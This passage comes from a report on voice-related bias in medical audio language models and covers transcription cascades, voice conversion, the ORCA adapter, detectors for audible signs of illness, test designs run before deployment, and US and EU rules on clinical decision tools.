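Using a cascade seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the words contain the answer. In Billa's tests, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 answered 79.3% of spoken commonsense questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for Ultravox, 62.8% for Qwen2-Audio and 80.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Replacing Whisper with a much smaller version lowered the cascade's score only to 78.7%. The cascade was also less affected by noise, though newer audio language models may handle noise better than the ones Billa tested.

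The main remaining danger is a misheard detail. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both misjudged a review, 66% of the errors involved a faulty transcript. Hippocratic AI's newer Polaris 6 Ultra uses the patient's medical record and the conversation so far to help its recogniser. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Jasmine Pennic, 2026) reports that misheard medicines or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls in 2,778 calls that clinicians reviewed. This is a large improvement, from about 33 errors to about six, but six errors are far too few to show whether patients with some accents still have a higher risk.

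An agent can also repeat important details back to the patient. Hippocratic AI's tests include checking whether a patient said "fifteen" or "fifty", and telling apart about 300 pairs of easily confused drugs, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. Confirming details helps every speaker, but patients the recogniser often mishears will have to answer more questions.

Better transcription can't recover words that the system never recorded. Lin and colleagues' survey of fairness in speech technology describes how software that decides when a speaker has finished can cut off people who pause for cognitive reasons. For example, it might cut off a patient with dementia halfway through a sentence.

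A cascade could also rewrite the transcript as a short clinical summary before making a recommendation, as in Singh and colleagues' tests with written cases, but it would have to avoid adding an age the patient had not given.

### Changing the voice

A developer could alter the voice, rather than remove it, before the audio language model receives it. Lowering the pitch of high voices reduced gender stereotyping in Holtermann and colleagues' experiment, but the software had side effects, so this approach could replace one bias with another.

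Voice conversion makes the same speech sound like a different speaker. A clinic could in principle convert every caller's voice to one standard voice. But converters often keep the original timing, and pace was the strongest cue to age in Skoog Waller and Eriksson's experiment, so an old-sounding caller might still sound old. The converter might also smooth out a tremor or slurring, or garble words in accents it handles badly. Lin and colleagues warn that crude attempts to remove speaker traits often make speech less useful.

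Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues have used voice conversion to study bias, not to remove it. None of the experiments described so far tested whether converting patients' voices makes medical advice more consistent. Until someone tests this, transcribing speech first is the better way to remove the voice, because developers can at least read the transcript and check what remains.

### Asking for a diagnosis and refusing to guess

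Requiring the model to give a diagnosis before a decision takes little effort and gives clinicians something to check. In the surgery experiment, this greatly reduced the average shift between text and audio but left the average age gap almost unchanged. The requirement is worth using to make decisions more consistent between text and audio, but other protections against age bias are still needed.

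A developer can also train a model to refuse to guess a speaker's gender or age. This stops the model from telling a patient something wrong or offensive about themselves, but the voice can still influence its other answers, as with GPT-4o Audio. Refusals also make testing harder, because experimenters can't easily tell whether the model failed to recognise a trait or declined to name it.

Asking patients for their age and sex is safer than guessing from their voices, although written labels increased stereotypical choices in Ambilduke and colleagues' tests. A system should ask for these details only when they affect the decision, and should ask about frailty directly instead of inferring it from age.

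### The ORCA adapter

Tam and Chen call for training methods that address bias and for new model designs before clinical use. Shamsaie and Modarressi have built one such method, ORCA, which tries to separate voice from meaning without deleting either. It adds a small network to an existing audio encoder and leaves the encoder's own weights unchanged. If z is the encoder's output, the adapter produces

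z′ = z + correction(z)

The correction starts at zero, so the adapted encoder initially behaves like the original. Training then changes the correction's 1.9 million parameters, with three main components:

- Three heads each turn z′ into 128 numbers. One head learns to identify the sentence, another the voice and another the speaking style. Training pulls together recordings with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.
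- A penalty discourages the heads from using overlapping directions. For any two heads, it is the average squared cosine of the angles between their sets of directions. If every angle were 60 degrees, the cosine would be 0.5 and the penalty 0.25. At right angles, the penalty would be zero.
- Each training batch has 384 recordings, divided equally among the 24 synthetic voices in TRIAD, so that no accent or age group dominates.

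For the encoder WavLM, ORCA cut the leakage between voice and meaning by 72%, from 0.29 to 0.08. In the leakage theorem, the typical gap between groups is proportional to the square root of the leakage. If nothing else changes, the theorem therefore predicts that

new gap / old gap = √(0.08 / 0.29) ≈ 0.53

The measured accent gap fell to 46% of its original size. Shamsaie and Modarressi also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. The table compares the measured accent gaps with those the square-root rule predicts.

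| Version of WavLM | Leakage | Predicted accent gap | Measured accent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | – | 0.041 |
| Full ORCA | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| ORCA without the overlap penalty | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ORCA without balanced batches | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The predictions are all within the margin of error of 0.006. Still, the theorem describes the gap in a readout's scores rather than the accent gap, so part of the agreement may be luck. For Whisper, leakage fell from 0.51 to 0.11. The rule predicted that 46% of the accent gap would remain, but only 35% did.

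ORCA also helped with real speech. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained a simple recogniser on WavLM's output and tested it on a collection of international English accents. The word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best. The gap between the two shrank by about a third, less than it did on synthetic speech, but every accent group benefited.

These results may overstate how well ORCA works. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained it partly on TRIAD, the same synthetic corpus they used to measure leakage, and partly on samples from real-speech collections that they also used for testing. The improvement could be smaller with new speakers and sentences. They also tested encoders with simple readouts rather than a complete audio language model. Whisper's word error rate stayed the same because its transcription system bypassed the adapter. For the adapter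 to affect medical advice, a developer would have to connect the language model to ORCA's output and probably retrain the model.

ORCA addresses only one of the ways a voice could change a recommendation. It is designed to reduce the overlap between voice and meaning, but it keeps information about the speaker, so a model could still infer that a patient is old and recommend surgery less often. But ORCA slightly improved WavLM's ability to distinguish voices and speaking styles, so it may preserve more signs of illness than a method that removes information about the speaker. TRIAD can't show whether it does, because its ten styles include whispering and sadness but not wheezing or slurring.

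### Keeping the signs of illness

The strongest protection against voice bias is a cascade, which transcribes the patient's speech and gives the model only the text. However, the transcript leaves out signs of illness in the voice, so the model might recommend sending home a patient who gasps "I'm fine" during an asthma attack.

Comparing a patient's voice with their own earlier recordings should reduce bias between speakers. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* describes an ongoing study of an asthma monitoring tool that looks for changes in the patient's recorded voice, calculates a risk score for respiratory symptoms and sends alerts. If a patient has always been hoarse, or has slurred their words since childhood, their usual speech becomes the baseline. This method can't be used for first-time callers, who have no earlier recordings.

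Another option is to let a cascade give the advice and have a separate detector check the recording for a short list of clinical signs. The detector could pass a call to a nurse but never lower the call's urgency. Patients could then get extra attention because of their voice, but never less care than their words alone would have secured.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 callers have a serious problem that is audible but doesn't appear in the transcript. A detector that finds 60% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other callers would correctly flag 12 patients and wrongly flag 49. The clinic would need enough nurses for 61 extra calls. It would also have to check the detection and false-alarm rates for each group, since a detector trained mostly on young voices might flag ordinary ageing as illness or miss breathlessness in older people.

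This arrangement seems safer than giving an audio language model everything and relying on it to use only the relevant parts. But its success depends on the detector, and the triage and pain experiments suggest that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough to serve as one.

### A test before deployment

A clinic needs to test the whole system, including the phone line, because any of these measures may have failed. A useful test could have the following parts.

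| Part | What the testers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Many voices | At least 25 speakers in each group read the same cases | Speaker effects |
| Repeated runs | Run each recording three times, and have speakers record some cases twice | The noise floor |
| Written cases | Give the system the same words as text | Modality shifts |
| Transcripts | Try the system's own transcript alone, then the recording with a correct transcript | Misheard words |
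| Signs of illness | Compare recordings with and without clinically relevant sounds | Missed emergencies and false alarms |
| Real calls | Compare the system's advice with that of clinicians who listened to the call | Problems that prepared recordings miss |

Clinicians would choose the cases and include many borderline ones, such as a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen but no fever. Before anyone sees the results, they would mark the cases in which age or sex should change the advice.

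The number of speakers determines how small a gap the test can detect. Suppose recommendation rates typically vary by five percentage points between speakers in the same group. With n speakers in each of two groups, the approximate 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × 5 × √(2 / n)

With six speakers per group, as in the surgery experiment's age comparison, the margin is 5.7 points. It falls to 2.8 points with 25 speakers and 1.4 with 100. Adding more cases can't make up for having few speakers. In a simulation with Shamsaie and Modarressi's 24 voices, a permutation test detected a true gap of nine points, but many important gaps could be smaller.

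Testers should also count how often the advice for the same case changes between voices, beyond the noise floor. Clinicians would then classify each change by its likely harm. They might accept 3% of routine cases switching between "book an appointment" and "speak to a nurse", but not a patient with signs of a heart attack being told to rest at home.

Very rare failures require a large test. If a failure has probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation:

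highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If 50 speakers each record 60 emergency cases and the system makes no dangerous mistakes, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. The real uncertainty is larger, because recordings by the same speaker are not independent. A clinic that expects a million calls a year may want stronger evidence.

Real patients interrupt, hesitate and answer in one or two words, so testers should also use real calls, with the patients' consent. Different speakers can read transcripts of those calls aloud, which keeps the natural wording and lets testers compare voices. Testers should then play every recording through the phone system that patients will use. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, a problem that studio recordings would not show.

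The clinic could then run the system silently while nurses continue to make the decisions. This would show how often its advice differs from theirs for each group of patients, without putting patients at risk. The clinic would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever the vendor updates a model.

Patients' impressions of bias may identify a real problem, but controlled comparisons like these are needed to establish whether the voice caused it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues assigned replies to different voices at random, but one participant still thought the AI responded better to male voices and took them more seriously.

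Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a broader evaluation, published in the journal Frontiers in Digital Health in October. It covers six areas:

- recognising clinically important speech
- preserving what the patient meant
- fitting local clinical practice
- recognising danger and transferring the patient to a human who can help
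- making sure the patient understands the spoken advice and can act on it
- governance of the whole process

Hussein's proposal also has clinicians decide in advance which failures are critical. A system has to pass every safety gate, however good its average performance. In a hypothetical example, a Somali-language system for follow-up after surgery does well overall but misses a warning sign, and that failure alone could be enough to prevent its use.

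This rule is better than a single fairness score because a small average gap could still include one dangerous failure. The test above stops at the recommendation, but Hussein's plan also covers what happens after the system speaks, which matters because the right advice doesn't make a patient safer if they misunderstand it. Adding the fixed-words comparison to the plan would let testers check whether the speaker's voice caused a failure. Hussein describes the framework as untested. He sensibly sets no universal thresholds, since a missed warning sign matters more on a triage line than in an appointment reminder.

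### Rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A voice agent that helps a hospital decide which callers need a nurse would probably count, even if its vendor calls it non-diagnostic.

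Hospitals and other organisations that use these tools must make reasonable efforts to identify those with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. They had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned that policy changes, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement uncertain.

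It is unclear how the duty to identify tools applies to voice. A recording contains strong clues to the speaker's age and sex, even though it has no field labelled with either. Accent is closely connected to national origin but is not itself on the list of protected traits. A hospital that ignored these clues would take a legal risk, because the general ban on discrimination through such tools applies even when a trait is not a separate input.

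In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended its ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), and the rest of the rule remains in force. But the health department can't use the struck-down provisions to protect a transgender patient from discrimination based on gender identity, which could matter if a model misjudges the patient's sex from their voice.

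The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for ambulances. Their providers will have to examine training and test data for bias, manage risks and allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists itself, such as emergency triage, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A voice system that recommends treatment could fall into the second category. In that case, a hospital that buys one before August 2028 would have to ask the vendor for evidence about bias, because the Act wouldn't yet require it.
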